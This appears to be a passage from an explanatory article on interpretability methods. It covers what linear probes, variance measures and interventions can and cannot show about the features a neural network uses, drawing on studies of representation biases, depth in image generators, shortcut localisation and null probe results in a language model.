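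In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly the network represented each feature. They predicted the network's internal states from the feature's value and calculated the share of the variance explained. In the last layer before the answers, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

For example, suppose the easy feature sets one internal number to +3 or −3, and the hard feature sets another to +1 or −1. The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total. Yet the next layer can read both signs equally well. Reversing the hard answer also takes a smaller change, as Lampinen and colleagues found when they edited their network. They could reverse either answer without affecting the other, unless the change was extremely large.

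Part of the gap arose because the network learned the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, each of which leaves a different pattern in its internal states. The gap disappeared when the network was trained on the hard feature first and the analysis also counted every pattern of that feature's four inputs. Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

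Networks don't always represent the easiest features most strongly. With pictures of single objects, ordinary CNNs represented colour most strongly, but ResNets represented shape most strongly even though they learned it more slowly than colour. With three objects in each picture and a different set of questions, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. So even the order of features by strength can depend on the training task.

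In the earlier experiment by Hermann and Lampinen, the strength of a feature's signal did give some evidence of whether the network used that feature. Their network had to give one answer, and an easy feature and a hard feature both helped predict it. The network relied more on the easy feature even when the easy feature matched the answer only 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time. Probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. So when two features compete to predict one answer, a weak signal for one of them may mean that the network ignores it, but this doesn't hold when the task requires both.

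Comparisons between networks can go wrong for the same reason. Hermann and Lampinen found that a network trained on both features had internal states very similar to those of a network trained only on the easy one. Someone who compared the two could easily have missed that only one computed the hard feature. Interventions don't fully solve this problem, because testers usually edit features they have already found. A strong edit to one feature can also hide the effects of others, making that feature look like the only cause.

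### Depth behind a crooked picture

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) looked for three-dimensional information inside the image generator Stable Diffusion. Linear probes could recover from its internal states how near each part of the scene was and which parts belonged to the main object. This information appeared early in generation, when the picture still looked like noise to people. Editing the internal states changed the layout of the finished picture.

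This result can be consistent with the errors in perspective and shadows that Sarkar and colleagues found in pictures from similar generators. Rough depth is enough to put a chair in front of a wall, while correct perspective requires distant edges to agree closely. An edge drawn two degrees off misses a vanishing point 1,000 pixels away by about 35 pixels. A correct shadow also depends on the position of the light, which depth information doesn't include. And a generator might use depth for the overall layout but draw the details mostly from local patterns.

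The labels used to train such a probe are also a problem, because a generated picture doesn't show a real room and so has no true distances. Testers have to estimate depth from the picture itself. If the perspective is wrong, even a perfectly accurate probe will report depths that no real room could have. A tester could check whether depth inside the generator is less consistent for pictures with faulty perspective than for others. If it is equally consistent, the errors probably arise when the generator turns depth into lines.

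### Where a shortcut sits

Probes show where a network encodes a shortcut but not how much each layer contributes to the network's errors. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured this by training different parts of a network on skewed or clean data. In the skewed data, a shortcut such as the background nearly always matched the label, and in the clean data it didn't help predict the label. They tested every network on clean data.

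Suppose a network trained on clean data gets 10% of the test wrong and one trained on skewed data gets 30% wrong. The tester wants to know how much of the 20-point difference comes from the early layers. These invented results show the two measures that Tsoy and Konstantinov used:

| Early layers trained on | Later layers trained on | Error | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed data | Clean data | 16% | The early layers lost core information worth 6 points (16 − 10) |
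| Clean data | Skewed data | 25% | The shortcut in skewed early layers adds 5 points (30 − 25) |

They trained the versions side by side so that every layer received the same amount of training. They tested four network designs on Waterbirds, CelebA and small photographs with a digit in the corner that usually matched the label. No single block of layers accounted for the whole effect. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later ones mostly by losing information about the core feature.

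Retraining the cow classifier's last layer can therefore recover only the information that the earlier layers have kept. The location of the shortcut varied considerably between datasets and designs, so the best layer to probe in one study may not be the best in another.

### When a probe finds nothing

A probe may fail because the network lacks a feature or because the probe can't detect it. *Representation biases* gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of the second case. This technique lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the system uses information that looks like noise to anyone without the key.

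In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) encountered a more ordinary version of the problem while studying prospective representations, which are internal states about possible futures. Google's language model Gemma 4 read a description of two branching paths and chose A or B. Sion tested whether the model's internal state just before the answer contained information about a particular point on the path it didn't choose. To succeed, a probe of that state had to pick the point from six candidates in both of two related puzzles. It succeeded in 2.0% of 293 pairs, slightly below the 2.8% expected from guessing. A simple method that used features of the text and the model's choice, but not its internal states, succeeded in 19.5%.

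Follow-up tests showed that the probe couldn't even identify labels printed in the prompt for the chosen path, so its failure on the unchosen path was weak evidence that the model didn't represent that path. The probe had represented each label by a fixed code that ignored the label's place in the puzzle. A version that used the model's internal states for the labels got 69% of pairs right on development data. However, only two labels were possible at that point on the paths, so identifying the chosen one was enough to work out the other. A method that did this got 82%.

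Sion therefore redesigned the puzzles. The two puzzles in each new pair had the same choice and labels, but the unchosen path had two possible continuations, and a different one led to a reward in each puzzle. Sion also added positive controls, features that a working probe should find. The probe picked out the first point on the chosen path from 12 candidates 89% of the time, and identified the chosen continuation 76% of the time. It identified the unchosen continuation 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

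This second null result is more informative because the probe had passed its controls. Even so, Sion concludes only that this probe didn't detect the unchosen continuation under these conditions. The order of the lines in the prompt also affected the probe's accuracy, which was 70% when the lines that differed came before the labels the probe used. That accuracy could reflect information stored with the labels, or an interaction between the labels and the state before the answer, so it doesn't show that the model imagined the other path.

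### Combining behaviour and internal evidence

In the table below, internal evidence is "present" if a probe with suitable controls can read the feature and if changing the feature changes the output as expected. It is "absent" if a tester has looked for this evidence and not found it.

| Behavioural test | Internal evidence | What a tester may conclude | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Present | The network uses the feature on inputs like those tested, perhaps along with other features | Remove the feature and see whether the network still passes, then try conflict items from other settings |
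| Pass | Absent | The network has some way to pass, which may be a proxy or the feature in a form the probe can't read | Try conflict items, then other labels, layers and probes with positive controls |
| Fail | Present | The network can use the feature, so the failure may come from a weak signal, a competing proxy or another demand of the task | Read the feature on the failed items, strengthen or correct it, and see whether the answers improve |
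| Fail | Absent | The network may lack a usable representation, provided that both tests were sensitive enough to find one | Remove auxiliary demands, check the probe on a known feature, and repeat both tests on new items |
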